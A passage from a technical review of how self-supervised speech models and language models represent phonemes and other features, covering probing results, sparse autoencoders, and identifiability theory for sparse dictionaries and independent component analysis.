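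Errors in the categories are hard to separate from errors in the boundaries, so these results don't establish that the categories are mostly right. An insertion in this test means that some frames within a phoneme received a token belonging to a different phoneme. Dividing a phoneme into finer variants, such as the /p/ of "pin" and the /p/ of "spin", would not cause an insertion, because the scoring would assign both variants to /p/. But if a vowel lasts 60 milliseconds, or three frames, and only the middle frame is assigned to another vowel, the output contains two extra sounds. Many insertions may therefore come from brief errors of category, and Poli and colleagues suggest that smoothing the tokens over neighbouring frames would remove many of them.

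They give no such split for the harder test, but the error rates imply a minimum number of insertions. Each phoneme in the reference can be substituted or deleted only once, so substitutions and deletions together cannot exceed 100 per cent. An error rate of 120 per cent therefore includes at least 20 insertions for every 100 reference phonemes, and HuBERT's worst rate, 265 per cent, includes at least 165.

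Poli and colleagues attribute the harder test's difficulty to the one-to-one rule rather than to the smaller number of tokens. Silence and common vowels such as /a/ get several tokens each, while rare phonemes get few. Once /a/ has received one token, the rule forces its other tokens onto phonemes they fit badly, and a switch between two tokens within one /a/ then counts as a new sound. SpidR's tokens also came from k-means in the harder test, so the rule is not the only difference between its two columns. HuBERT used k-means in both tests, and its error still rose by about 80 points.

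A learner given only sound also has little basis for merging the two kinds of /p/, because it isn't told which differences in sound distinguish words. This explains some of the splitting, but not the tokens that mix different phonemes.

### What the activations contain before clustering

Poli and colleagues also tested the activations directly, with a measure called ABX. It checks whether two recordings of the same three-sound sequence, such as /bag/, are closer to each other than to a recording of a sequence that differs in one sound, such as /beg/. Guessing would be wrong half the time. On the test languages, the two models trained on fewer languages, HuBERT and SpidR, had almost the same ABX error rates (5.5 and 5.1 per cent), although the phone error rates of their tokens were 98 and 62 per cent respectively. Much of the difference between the models must therefore come from how activations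 are converted to tokens.

Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, found a regular structure in such activations. The sounds [d] and [t] differ in voicing (vibration of the vocal folds), as do [b] and [p]. If a model represents voicing as a direction, subtracting the activation vector for [t] from that for [d] and adding that for [p] should give a vector close to that for [b]. They tested 236 sets of four sounds from recordings of English speakers. They counted a set as a success if the computed vector's average similarity to [b] was higher than that of a randomly chosen different sound but lower than that of another recording of [b].

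HuBERT succeeded on 94 per cent of the sets, WavLM (a related model) on 92 per cent and wav2vec 2.0 on 61 per cent. The test is lenient, because [p] and [d] already resemble [b] more than most sounds do. The comparison with ordinary acoustic measurements is more informative. The same arithmetic worked for 19 per cent of the sets with MFCCs and for none with another common spectral representation. On recordings from 95 other languages, WavLM reached 93 per cent, but HuBERT fell to 45 per cent. All three models had learned only from English, and two thirds of the sets from these languages included a sound that English lacks.

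To see what the directions do, Choi and colleagues computed a voicing direction by subtracting the average activation for voiceless consonants from the average for voiced ones. They added different amounts of it to WavLM's activations and used a separately trained network to convert the results back into sound. Adding more of it to a [b] made voicing start earlier. Adding a direction for lip rounding gave the vowel [i] the acoustic signs of rounding, although English has no rounded vowel of that kind. The changes were gradual, which suggests that these models represent voicing and rounding as matters of degree.

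The experiment meets only part of the standard for calling a variable the network's own. Changing the activations altered the output of the network that produced the sound, not WavLM's own predictions. The researchers also needed phonetic labels to find the directions, so they have shown that unlabelled training creates the structure, but not that a learner can find it without labels.

A follow-up study suggests one reason it is hard to pick out. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, found that single frames contain information about the previous and next sounds as well as the current one. The direction for "the current sound is voiced" is almost at right angles to the direction for "the previous sound is voiced", so one vector can represent both separately. As a voiced sound begins, the signal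 for "next sound voiced" falls and the signal for "current sound voiced" rises. On average, the two cross at the boundary marked by human annotators.

K-means compares whole vectors, so it may put an /a/ after /b/ and an /a/ after /s/ into different clusters because their frames also encode the preceding consonant. This would help explain why one phoneme corresponds to so many tokens, but it is still a conjecture.

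### What training adds

Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, trained HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 from scratch and tested probes at many points during training. After 100 training steps, a probe for 38 phonemes scored about 0.18 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. By the end of training, it scored 0.76 for HuBERT and 0.83 for wav2vec 2.0. Most of the phoneme information the probe detects therefore comes from training.

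By contrast, a probe for phoneme boundaries already scored 0.65 to 0.68 after 100 training steps and reached only 0.76 to 0.79 by the end. Even a nearly untrained network preserves enough of the sudden changes in the sound for a probe to find most boundaries, so boundary detection is weak evidence that a model has learned phonemes.

In HuBERT, the layer where the probe identified phonemes best also moved, from the fifth in the first round of training to the ninth in the second. The new labels are the likely cause, since the researchers compared the two rounds after equal numbers of updates, but they trained each model only once.

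The models also learn distinctions between units larger than the phoneme. A probe might identify words from their sounds alone, so Huo and Dunbar (2026), in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, tried to remove the phoneme information first. They estimated the average activation for each phoneme and subtracted it from every frame of that phoneme. They repeated this with sequences of two and three phonemes. Before subtraction, a probe identified the word from a single 20-millisecond frame with somewhat more than 90 per cent accuracy in the best layers. After the averages for three-phoneme sequences were subtracted, accuracy on words of three to six phonemes dropped substantially, but in those layers it stayed well above the accuracy of guessing the most common word of that length.

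The remaining information shows that activations within a single phoneme vary with the word around it. This information need not concern meaning, since the network could be combining sounds from further away. When Huo and Dunbar used an unlabelled method to group stretches of speech into words, subtracting the phoneme averages reduced the average difference in pronunciation between members of a group from 0.51 to 0.46, where 0 means identical. So information about one kind of category can make another harder to find, even when both are present.

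Very few labels are enough to extract the phonetic part. In *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping*, Bharadwaj, Choi and colleagues (2026) used less than a minute of transcribed speech to estimate directions for properties such as voicing and nasality. They measured how strongly each direction was present in a frame and looked up the sound with the best-matching properties in a table of more than 5,000 sounds. This method can name sounds that were absent from the transcribed speech. However, the table contains a good deal of human knowledge, because phonologists had already decided which properties distinguish speech sounds. Together, the labels and the table determine which of the many distinctions in the activations to use, and DiscoPhon's systems had to work without either.

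### Sparse autoencoders on speech models

K-means gives each frame one token, whereas a sparse autoencoder can describe it with several latents at once, such as one for the vowel and another for background noise. This seems better suited to activations that contain many kinds of information. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of HuBERT and of the encoder of Whisper, a speech recogniser. Each autoencoder had 6,144 latents, of which about 50 were active per frame. HuBERT had learned without labels, but Whisper had learned from 680,000 hours of speech with transcripts, so phonetic categories in its activations may come from the labels.

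The researchers labelled a latent with a phoneme if that phoneme accounted for more than half of the frames in which the latent was active. They counted a frame as correct if at least one of its active latents had the right label. By this measure, the latents identified 89 per cent of frames for HuBERT and 92 per cent for Whisper. Dozens of latents are active at once, so a frame can count as correct even if other active latents have the wrong labels. A high score is therefore much easier to achieve than on DiscoPhon, where each frame has a single token.

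Aparin and colleagues also found latents unrelated to phonemes. Some responded to laughter, sighs, sneezes or whispering, and a pair in HuBERT marked the beginning and end of speech. An automatic captioning system helped them find others that the labels in their data did not cover, for ringing alarms, high-pitched beeps, birdsong and guitar music. The captions were less useful for speech. For example, the system described a latent that responded to the sound "ba" as "a man is speaking".

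The researchers did not specify these categories in advance. As in 1988, though, the choice of recordings probably influenced which categories the learner found. Music made up about 45 per cent of the training data and other sounds about 15 per cent, and the researchers had given several non-speech collections extra weight.

Aparin and colleagues also trained a second set of sparse autoencoders on HuBERT from a different seed. They counted two latents as the same if both were active in more than half of the frames in which either was active. On speech, 7 per cent of the latents in the first layer had a counterpart in the other set, compared with 70 per cent in the tenth layer and 51 per cent in the last layer, the twelfth. The abstract's statement that over 50 per cent of latents are consistent therefore holds only for some layers. It also depends on the test recordings, since the figure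 for the last layer was 30 per cent on everyday sounds.

Another experiment measured how widely a single category is spread across the latents. The researchers used recordings of five people saying the letters of the alphabet and removed latents one after another, starting with those that best distinguished the letter "A". They had to remove 1,152 latents, or 19 per cent, before "A" was almost entirely unrecognisable. The other vowels remained recognisable until more than 27 per cent were gone. The information about "A" is partly separate from that about other vowels, but no small group of latents contains all of it. Aparin and colleagues note that in language models, removing a few tens of latents can erase a concept such as gender or occupation.

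For Whisper, they also tested whether changing latents affects the output. Whisper sometimes reports speech in recordings that contain none. Shifting 100 latents associated with this error reduced the share of such recordings in which it occurred from 37 to 11 per cent on average, and raised the word error rate on real speech only from 5.1 to 5.5 per cent. Tripling the shift almost eliminated the false reports but raised the word error rate to 98 per cent.

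## What theory says can be recovered

When Aparin and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on HuBERT from two seeds, only some of the latents matched. Elman and Zipser's copying networks also formed different units in different runs. More data might not have helped in either case. For some learning tasks, many different sets of hidden units provably do equally well, and the data then provide no basis for choosing the set that matches the causes.

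Mathematicians call a problem identifiable if the data, together with some stated assumptions, allow only one answer. They usually treat answers that differ only in the order or scale of the hidden units as the same, because it doesn't matter which unit represents a particular vowel or whether its activation runs from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 10.

### Remixing the hidden units

The clearest case is a linear autoencoder, a network trained to copy its input without applying a nonlinear function to its weighted sums. Its hidden activations are Ex and its output is DEx, where x is the input vector minus the average input, E is the matrix of weights into the hidden layer, and D is the matrix of weights out of it. Bourlard and Kamp (1988), in *Auto-association by multilayer perceptrons and singular value decomposition*, and Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural networks and principal component analysis*,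 showed that a network with k hidden units gets the lowest squared error by reproducing the part of each input that lies in the k-dimensional subspace of greatest variance, which is the space spanned by the first k principal components. Baldi and Hornik also proved that the error has no other local minimum in which training could get stuck.

So the data determine the subspace, but they don't determine the hidden units. For any invertible k-by-k matrix M,

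(DM⁻¹)(ME) = DE

and the remixed network gives the same output for every possible input. Suppose one hidden unit carries a number v for the vowel and another carries a number c for the consonant. A second network could have units that carry v + c and v − c instead. Its output weights would take half the sum of the two activations to get v and half the difference to get c, and it would copy every syllable equally well.

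The proof fails for the networks of 1988, which did squash their totals, because M can't be moved past a function that acts on each unit separately. In general, the only exact remixings left are to reorder the units or to reverse one, so that it is off where it used to be on. Near a total of 0, though, the squashing function is almost a straight line. A total of 1 gives 0.731, where the line would give 0.75. If the units stay in that range, remixing them adds very little error. Bourlard and Kamp also showed that squashing the hidden units cannot lower the error if the output units are linear, because the outputs still lie in a k-dimensional space and the principal components already provide the best one.

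None of this proves that the units Elman and Zipser found were arbitrary. Some were almost fully on or off, well outside the straight part of the curve. But accurate copying is not evidence that hidden units match causes, and if they do match, something besides the copying must explain why.

### What the L1 penalty assumes

A sparse autoencoder limits the activity of its latents, commonly with an L1 penalty. The training procedure adds up the absolute values of all the latents' activations, multiplies the total by a constant and adds the result to the reconstruction error. Each latent's direction has a fixed length of 1, because otherwise the training procedure could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

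Suppose there are two sources of strength 1, the first along the horizontal axis of a plane and the second along the vertical. A code can use these axes or axes turned by 45 degrees. Both reconstruct every input perfectly, but the penalty differs. When only the first source is active, the input is (1, 0), which the true axes describe with the values 1 and 0, and the turned axes with 0.71 and 0.71. When both are active, the input is (1, 1), and the turned axes need only one nonzero value, 1.41, while the true axes need two.

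| Active sources | Penalty, true axes | Penalty, turned axes | Penalty, true axes plus a latent for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

If a share p of the inputs has one active source and the rest have two, the average penalty is p + 2(1 − p), or 2 − p, along the true axes and 1.41 along the turned ones. The true axes therefore have the lower penalty only if more than about 59 per cent of the inputs have a single active source. (Inputs with no active source add no penalty on either set of axes.) Sparsity is an assumption about the data, and if the two sources usually occur together, the same penalty selects the wrong axes. This mistake cannot be detected from the reconstruction error.

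The last column of the table shows a learner with a spare latent, which it can assign to the combination. The penalty is then never higher than for the true axes alone, however rarely the sources coincide. This is a problem for the nine syllables, because each contains both a consonant and a vowel. Suppose for simplicity that the sounds just add, with all six phonemes at right angles and of strength 1. Describing [ba] as /b/ plus /a/ gives a penalty of 2, but using one latent for the whole syllable gives 1.41. With nine latents, the dictionary with the lower penalty therefore has one latent per syllable, although the speaker produced the syllables from six phonemes.

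### Independent causes

Independent component analysis (ICA) can determine the axes without assuming sparsity. It looks for sources that vary independently of one another. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains that independence is not enough when the sources have Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions, because a rotation of the sources fits equally well. For a linear mixture, non-Gaussian sources remove this ambiguity.

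Plotted against each other, two independent Gaussian sources of equal variance form a round cloud. The cloud looks the same from every angle, so any pair of perpendicular axes gives independent coordinates. Two independent sources spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square, and only axes parallel to its sides give independent coordinates. Coordinates measured along the diagonals are uncorrelated but not independent, because a point far out on one diagonal must be close to zero on the other.

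This guarantee holds for linear mixing, where the observations are weighted sums of the sources. Speech is not linear in this way, since the same tongue movement changes the sound differently depending on the position of the lips. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that if the mixing can be any function, there are always infinitely many solutions, and they described how to construct families of them. These solutions differ in more than order and scale, the trivial differences found in the linear case.

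Percentiles are enough to construct two independent "sources" from the sound's strength in two frequency ranges, x₁ and x₂. The first source is x₁ itself, and the second is the percentile of x₂ among all sounds with the same x₁. These percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 whatever the value of x₁, so the two sources are independent. Together they also determine x₂, so no information is lost. But x₁ is just one of the measurements, and the same method works with x₁ and x₂ swapped, so independence alone doesn't identify the true sources. Assuming that the sources are non-Gaussian doesn't help, because a nonlinear function can give any continuous variable any desired distribution.

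Locatello and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a similar result for a popular family of autoencoders that learn codes with independent components. A code is disentangled if each of its variables follows one cause of the data. The theorem assumes two or more independent causes with a probability density. Infinitely many one-to-one functions then turn these causes into new variables that have the same joint distribution, although each new variable depends on every cause almost everywhere. One such function converts each cause to a Gaussian variable through its percentiles, rotates the result and converts back. A generator that first undoes this function produces the same data from the new variables as the original generator produces from the causes. It is therefore impossible to tell from the data alone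 which variables are the causes.

They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods and seven data sets of images with known causes such as an object's shape and position. The random seed and the training settings affected disentanglement more than the choice of method did. Some runs separated the causes well. The theorem allows this because a network's design may happen to favour the right answer. But the researchers found no reliable way to pick out those runs without labels.

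### What restores a unique answer

Correlations over time can supply the missing constraint. Suppose two independent Gaussian sources have equal variance, but one changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 between successive moments, and the other changes fast, with a correlation of 0.1. Their sum and difference are uncorrelated at any single moment, so data from one moment can't distinguish these rotated axes from the true ones. But the sum now and the difference a moment ago have a correlation of (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4, while the same correlation between the true sources is 0. If both sources changed at the same rate, it would be 0 for the sum and difference too, and could not identify the true axes.

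Some methods based on correlations over time can recover the sources of nonlinear mixtures too, though not their order, according to the review of earlier work in *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026). Speech has plenty of structure over time, since a voice stays the same for a whole recording while the phonemes change several times a second. The nine-syllable networks of 1988 could not learn from changes between one input and the next, because each recording was a separate example. Elman's later networks and HuBERT do learn from order, but that doesn't mean they meet the conditions of these theorems.

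Another way to recover the sources is to observe a second variable alongside the data. Even an arbitrary invertible mixture can have a unique solution if the sources are independent given that variable and their distributions vary enough with it. The variable could be a class label, but then the learning would no longer be unlabelled. In speech, the time of the recording or the identity of the speaker could be used instead, without anyone labelling phonetic categories.

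Sparse autoencoders rely on causes being rarely active and having directions that overlap only weakly. They usually have more latents than the layer has dimensions because, under the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. In the plane of the earlier example, the horizontal, the vertical and the diagonal are three directions in two dimensions. The point (1, 1) can be described either as the horizontal and vertical together or as the diagonal alone. If at most one direction can be active at a time, only the diagonal description is allowed.

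In general, if at most k directions are active at once and no set of 2k or fewer directions is linearly dependent, each vector can be written as a combination of at most k directions in only one way. If there were two different ways, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero, so those directions would be linearly dependent.

That rule assumes that the directions are already known. Theorems about learning them from data usually assume a particular model of how the data were generated. For example, *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) cites a proof by Cui and colleagues that sparse autoencoders recover extremely sparse features, provided that no two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. This restriction is severe because a space can hold at most twice as many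 such directions as it has dimensions, so the theorem does not cover superposition with more features than that.

### Training that ends in the wrong place

In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) examine how these methods can fail even if their main premise holds. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of feature directions of length 1, each multiplied by a non-negative strength. They also assume that the features are independent and that each is inactive with probability at least S. Their loss is the reconstruction error, and sparsity comes from the activation function rather than a penalty.

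The first result proved is that reconstruction error can be zero even when the learner has found none of the features. For inputs with one active feature, zero error requires only that the learner reproduce each feature's direction when that feature occurs alone. For example, two features along (1, 0) and (0, 1) can be reconstructed by three latents along (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), each of which outputs the input's component along its own direction, or 0 if that component is negative. The input (1, 0) activates the first two latents at 0.71 each, and their contributions, (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), add up to the input. The input (0, 1) is reconstructed in the same way by the first and third latents. Every latent is at least 45 degrees away from both features. An L1 penalty would rule this solution out, since the penalty is 1.41 here and 1 for latents along the true features, and so would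 a rule that only one latent may be active. The result therefore applies to reconstruction alone, and whether the learner finds the features depends on how it enforces sparsity.

Their other main result is about spurious minima, where training can stop even though a better solution exists. In their example, the learner has two latents for two sources, and only one latent can be active at a time. The first latent responds to both sources with an activation of 1 and outputs (0.5, 0.5), halfway between them. The second never responds, so training doesn't correct it. The squared error is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for each source, or 1 in total, whereas two correctly placed latents would bring it to 0. But changing only the first latent's output worsens the reconstruction of one source by at least as much as it improves the other, and changing only its input weights doesn't help either.

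Tang and colleagues generalise this to any division of the features among the latents that some set of input weights can produce and in which at least one latent responds to several features. Every such division has a partial minimum with an error above zero. At a partial minimum, changing only the input weights or only the output weights cannot reduce the error while each latent keeps responding to the same features. Changing both together might still reduce it, and the researchers do not prove that ordinary training ends at these minima. They do report that the final error was lower when they reset silent latents while training a sparse autoencoder on the language model Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that the autoencoder had been stuck, but the lower error does not prove that it then found more of the model's features.

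The proofs also require far more sparsity than most data have. They replace the true error with one that counts only inputs with a single active feature. The two differ by at most n²C(1 − S)², where n is the number of features, C is the largest possible squared error, and 1 − S is the fraction of the time each feature is active. Tang and colleagues state this bound for features that are active at most 1/n of the time. At exactly 1/n, the bound equals C and rules nothing out, so it is informative only when features are rarer. In their main synthetic test, each of 1,000 features is active 1 per cent of the time, so about ten are active per input, and the bound is 100 times C.

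They propose narrowing down the solutions by tying some latents to known directions during training. With real data, they obtain these directions by averaging the activations for labelled groups of images, so the method still needs labels.

### What the best dictionary looks like

Dorrell makes no assumption about how the data arose. He asks what any dictionary must look like if it minimises

squared reconstruction error + 2λ × (sum of activations)

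where the activations cannot be negative, the directions have length 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The learner may also add a constant vector, b, to every reconstruction.

For two latents, his main condition takes a simple form. Let θ be the angle between their directions, let z₂ be the activation of the second latent, and suppose that it is sometimes 0. Over all the inputs on which the first latent is off, compute

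z₂ / (average of z₂ over all inputs) − 1

In an optimal dictionary, −cos θ must lie between the lowest and the highest of these values. If the latents are sparse and independent, the values start at −1 and go well above 1, so every angle is allowed. But if the first latent stands for "dog" and the second for "labrador", the second is off whenever the first is off, so the only value is −1. Then cos θ must be 1, which means the two directions are identical. An optimal dictionary therefore never contains both a category and one of its subcategories as separate latents.

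Researchers had seen these consequences in practice as feature splitting and feature absorption. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces a broad latent with several narrow ones. In feature absorption, the broad latent remains but does not activate when a narrower one does, so a "dog" latent in effect represents any dog except a labrador. Tang and colleagues treat absorption as a partial minimum in which training gets stuck. If Dorrell is right, better training would not remove absorption, because the best solution also contains it.

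Linguistic categories often form such hierarchies. An [a] is always a vowel, so an optimal dictionary could not have one latent for [a] and another for all vowels. Elman's word classes also form a tree, and a sparse dictionary would have to represent it at a single level. If a sparse autoencoder finds a latent for [a] but none for vowels in general, the speech model may still represent both.

Data that are not sparse cause a different distortion. Dorrell shows that, for a single variable and a small λ, the optimal dictionary uses one latent if the variable is at its minimum more than half the time, and otherwise uses two latents that point in opposite directions. The constant b settles at the median because that minimises the sum of absolute deviations. If most values are at the minimum, the median is there too, so all deviations point the same way and one latent is enough. Loudness in continuous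 speech would probably be split into "louder than usual" and "quieter than usual", even if a network represented it as one quantity. Dorrell notes that other researchers had found such opposite pairs in sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma 2, a language model.

Adding latents has no natural stopping point either. If two latents are active for an input, a single latent pointing at that input can reproduce it with less total activity. For example, if two perpendicular latents of unit length each have an activity of 1, their total is 2, while a single unit-length latent needs only about 1.41. With enough latents, an optimal dictionary therefore has one for every direction in which data lie from b. In the extreme case, each input has its own latent, and the dictionary no longer groups anything. How fine the categories are depends partly on the number of latents, which the researcher chooses.

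Small features can also drop out. Once every reconstruction is within λ of its target, adding another latent cannot lower the total loss. A feature that changes the activations by less than λ can therefore be missing from an optimal dictionary of any size. The hard feature that Lampinen and colleagues describe, which explained little of the variance, is the sort that could be lost.

Dorrell's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can satisfy them and still be wrong. They also describe the best possible activations, which a real sparse autoencoder can only approximate because it computes its activations in one simple step. He therefore checked a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small, an early language model. About 3,700 latents were active enough to test, and none of their roughly 14 million pairs violated the condition on the training text. Some pairs did violate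 it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a latent for French loan words was active on much of the French text, including whenever a certain grammatical latent was active. The dictionary fits the mixture of data it was trained on, and other data would have produced other latents.

### Two kinds of identifiability

Zhou and Klindt compare two conclusions about how a layer may represent the causes. It may contain them up to a linear remixing, so that a linear probe can read every cause, or up to order and scale, so that each cause has its own unit. Their theorems, from October 2026, are about networks that learn from labels.

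The first assumption is that n causes, z, generate the input through a fixed, continuous and invertible function. The second is that the probability of each label is a softmax of W\*z, so weighted sums of the causes, one per label, determine the odds between labels. W\* has rank n′, the number of independent combinations of causes that matter for the labels. The network turns the input into m activations, h(z), and applies a linear readout U. The last assumption is that training reaches the lowest possible prediction error over the whole distribution, not just a sample.

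If m is at least n′, every optimal network satisfies

h(z) = Az + ν(z), with UA = W\*

The part the readout uses, Az, is a linear mixture of the causes. The other part, ν(z), does not affect the output and can be anything. If m is smaller than n′, the best network is nonlinear in the causes except in special cases, and linear recovery fails.

Recovering single causes from a mixture requires further assumptions, and Zhou and Klindt offer two sets. In the first, the label comes before the causes, as when someone thinks of a digit and then writes it. Given the label, the causes are independent, non-negative and exponentially distributed. All labels are equally common, and the causes are equally unpredictable under each label. The network has exactly as many units as there are causes, its activations cannot be negative, and the variance of its activations within each class is fixed. If training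 also selects the optimal network with the smallest average squared activity, each unit encodes exactly one cause.

In the second set, the causes come first and someone labels the result. At most k causes are active at once. The labels depend on the causes only through n′ measurements, A\*z, and every set of 2k or fewer columns of A\* is linearly independent. If m is at least n′, the network's matrix A discards exactly the same combinations of causes as A\* does. Only one sparse z can then produce a given Az, by the rule for sparse descriptions given earlier, even if there are many more causes than units.

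Zhou and Klindt regard this as an explanation for the success of sparse autoencoders, but it covers only part of the autoencoder's task. The theorem guarantees a unique answer when A is known, whereas a sparse autoencoder has only the activations and must also learn the directions. In Zhou and Klindt's simulations, a method that learned the directions without labels reached a correlation of about 0.86 with the true causes when only one was active at a time, and a lower correlation when more were active.

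They say the largest gap in their account is whether a true sparse process underlies real data, and suggest this may be a question that "no amount of data or theory will settle".

### Causes and the network's own variables

Even if such a process exists, recovering its causes is different from finding the variables that a network uses. The term ν(z) can carry any information about the input without affecting the output, much as Ravichander and colleagues' past-tense networks still encoded tense. A sparse autoencoder trained on the whole layer has to reconstruct ν(z) too, so some of its latents may describe real causes that the network does not use.

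A network can also use a quantity that is not one of the causes. Suppose a layer contains the two sources from the plane, they rarely occur together, and the next layer uses only their sum. All the conditions for recovery hold, and the L1 penalty selects the true axes. The resulting dictionary has a latent for each source but none for the sum, which lies along one of the turned axes that the penalty ruled out.

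## Sparse autoencoders on large language models

The largest trials of sparse autoencoders have been on language models. Researchers turned to autoencoders because the models' individual units were so hard to interpret.

A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward block, or MLP, with a wide row of hidden units. Like the hidden units of 1988, each adds up its weighted inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the total. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small language model in which one such unit responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to websites) and Korean text.

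### More features than units

According to the superposition hypothesis, such mixtures arise because the network represents more features than it has units. For example, a layer with two units can represent three features as directions in a plane, each 120 degrees from the other two. A later layer reads a feature by taking the component of the activation vector along that feature's direction and replacing any negative result with 0. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, its reading is 1. The other two readings are −0.5, which become 0, so all three are correct. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, each reads 0.5 instead of 1.

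The arrangement therefore works only if the features rarely occur together. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) makes the general point that without high sparsity, interference between overlapping directions cancels any benefit from the extra features.

Larger layers have room for many more directions that are almost at right angles to each other. In a space of 512 dimensions, two directions chosen at random typically have a cosine of about 0.04. If the correct value of a feature is 0 or 1, ten other active features of strength 1 would disturb its reading by about 0.14, which is tolerable. Five hundred would disturb it by about 1, making the reading useless.

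When a network represents more features than it has units, each unit has to help represent several features. Sharing a unit does the least harm when the features never occur together, which may be why the mixtures look so arbitrary. Bricken and colleagues give languages as an example, since a passage is seldom in two languages at once. In their model, the unit whose activity most closely tracked Arabic script responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

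Superposition isn't the only possible cause of mixed units. Bricken and colleagues first tried to prevent superposition by training models with very sparse activations, in some cases with only one unit active at a time. The units were still mixed, because a mixed unit can give better predictions even without superposition. Suppose there are four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token, and the model has a single unit that is either on or off. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token. If the unit is on for only one context, the model predicts that context's token with certainty, but when the unit is off it has to split its probability equally among the other three tokens. The average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the unit is on for two of the contexts, the model always gives each of two tokens a probability of ½, and the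 average loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69.

Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the model would not produce units that each have a single meaning, so they left it unchanged and decomposed its activations after training.

### From activations to a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder learns from the activation vectors x that one layer of the finished model produces, one for each token of a large body of text. Its encoder calculates an activation for each latent:

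z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

W_enc is a matrix of weights, b_enc holds one constant per latent, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The decoder then adds up the latents' directions, each multiplied by its activation:

x̂ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Here d_i is the direction of latent i, and b_dec is a constant vector. Training adjusts all the weights and constants to minimise the average over tokens of

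‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z_i ‖d_i‖

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 penalty, with strength λ. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used this version in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The lengths of the directions can vary in this version, so the penalty includes them.

The usual measure of how well x̂ matches x is explained variance, which compares the error with that of always guessing the average activation vector, x̄:

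explained variance = 1 − average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²

Elman and Zipser's 1988 copying networks had to find a short code because they had far fewer hidden units than inputs. The autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely has 512 inputs and 4,096 latents, so copying would be trivial without a sparsity penalty. The autoencoder could assign two latents to each input number, one for its positive part and one for its negative part, and reproduce everything with 1,024 latents that are no easier to interpret than the original units. The L1 penalty discourages this solution because about half of those latents would be active at every token. A sparse autoencoder's code is short because few latents are active at a time, and those few can be different for every input.

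The encoder applies weights and a cutoff in a single step, although more powerful methods exist for finding the best sparse description of a vector. Bricken and colleagues preferred the simple encoder partly because it can handle billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger method might extract features that the model's own layers could not. Powerful probes raise a similar objection, because they can identify a category that the network itself has never computed.

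### Keeping few latents active

As a side effect, the L1 penalty lowers every activation, including those that are correct. Suppose one latent has the correct direction, of length 1, and the feature's true strength is a. The autoencoder minimises (a − z)² + λz, where z is the latent's activation, so the best z is a − λ/2, or 0 if that is negative. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 is recorded as 0.9, and a feature weaker than 0.1 is recorded as 0.

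Several later designs limit the number of active latents more directly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses TopK, which keeps the k largest activations for each token and sets the rest to 0. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of tokens, so a complicated token can have more active latents than a simple one (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*). JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent during training. It sets activations below the threshold to 0 and leaves those above it unchanged.

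The following example applies each method to two tokens and four latents. TopK keeps at most two latents per token, BatchTopK keeps at most two per token on average, and JumpReLU uses a threshold of 0.5 for every latent.

| Method | Token with totals 3.0, 2.0, 1.5, 0.2 | Token with totals 1.0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.0, 2.0, 1.5, 0.2 | 1.0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |
| TopK | 3.0, 2.0 | 1.0, 0.3 |
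| BatchTopK | 3.0, 2.0, 1.5 | 1.0 |
| JumpReLU | 3.0, 2.0, 1.5 | 1.0 |

TopK has to drop a fairly strong latent from the first token while keeping a weak one for the second.

Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, learn to reconstruct the activations from nested groups of latents. The smallest group must reconstruct them by itself, and so must each larger group that contains it, up to the full dictionary. A small group can reconstruct the activations well only if its latents represent broad features, so this design should keep more specific latents from absorbing a general one.

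In all these methods, the researcher chooses the number of latents and how many may be active. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure that would identify the best dictionary but did not find one. They tried adding the information needed to describe the dictionary's activations to the information needed to describe its errors, but the total didn't generally match how interpretable the latents seemed. Templeton and colleagues used the training loss as a proxy and said they had little confidence that it was the best proxy.

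### How a latent gets its name

A trained dictionary is a list of numbered directions. To find out what latent 3450 responds to, researchers search a large body of text for the tokens on which it is active and look for what those tokens have in common. They also check which next tokens the latent makes more likely.

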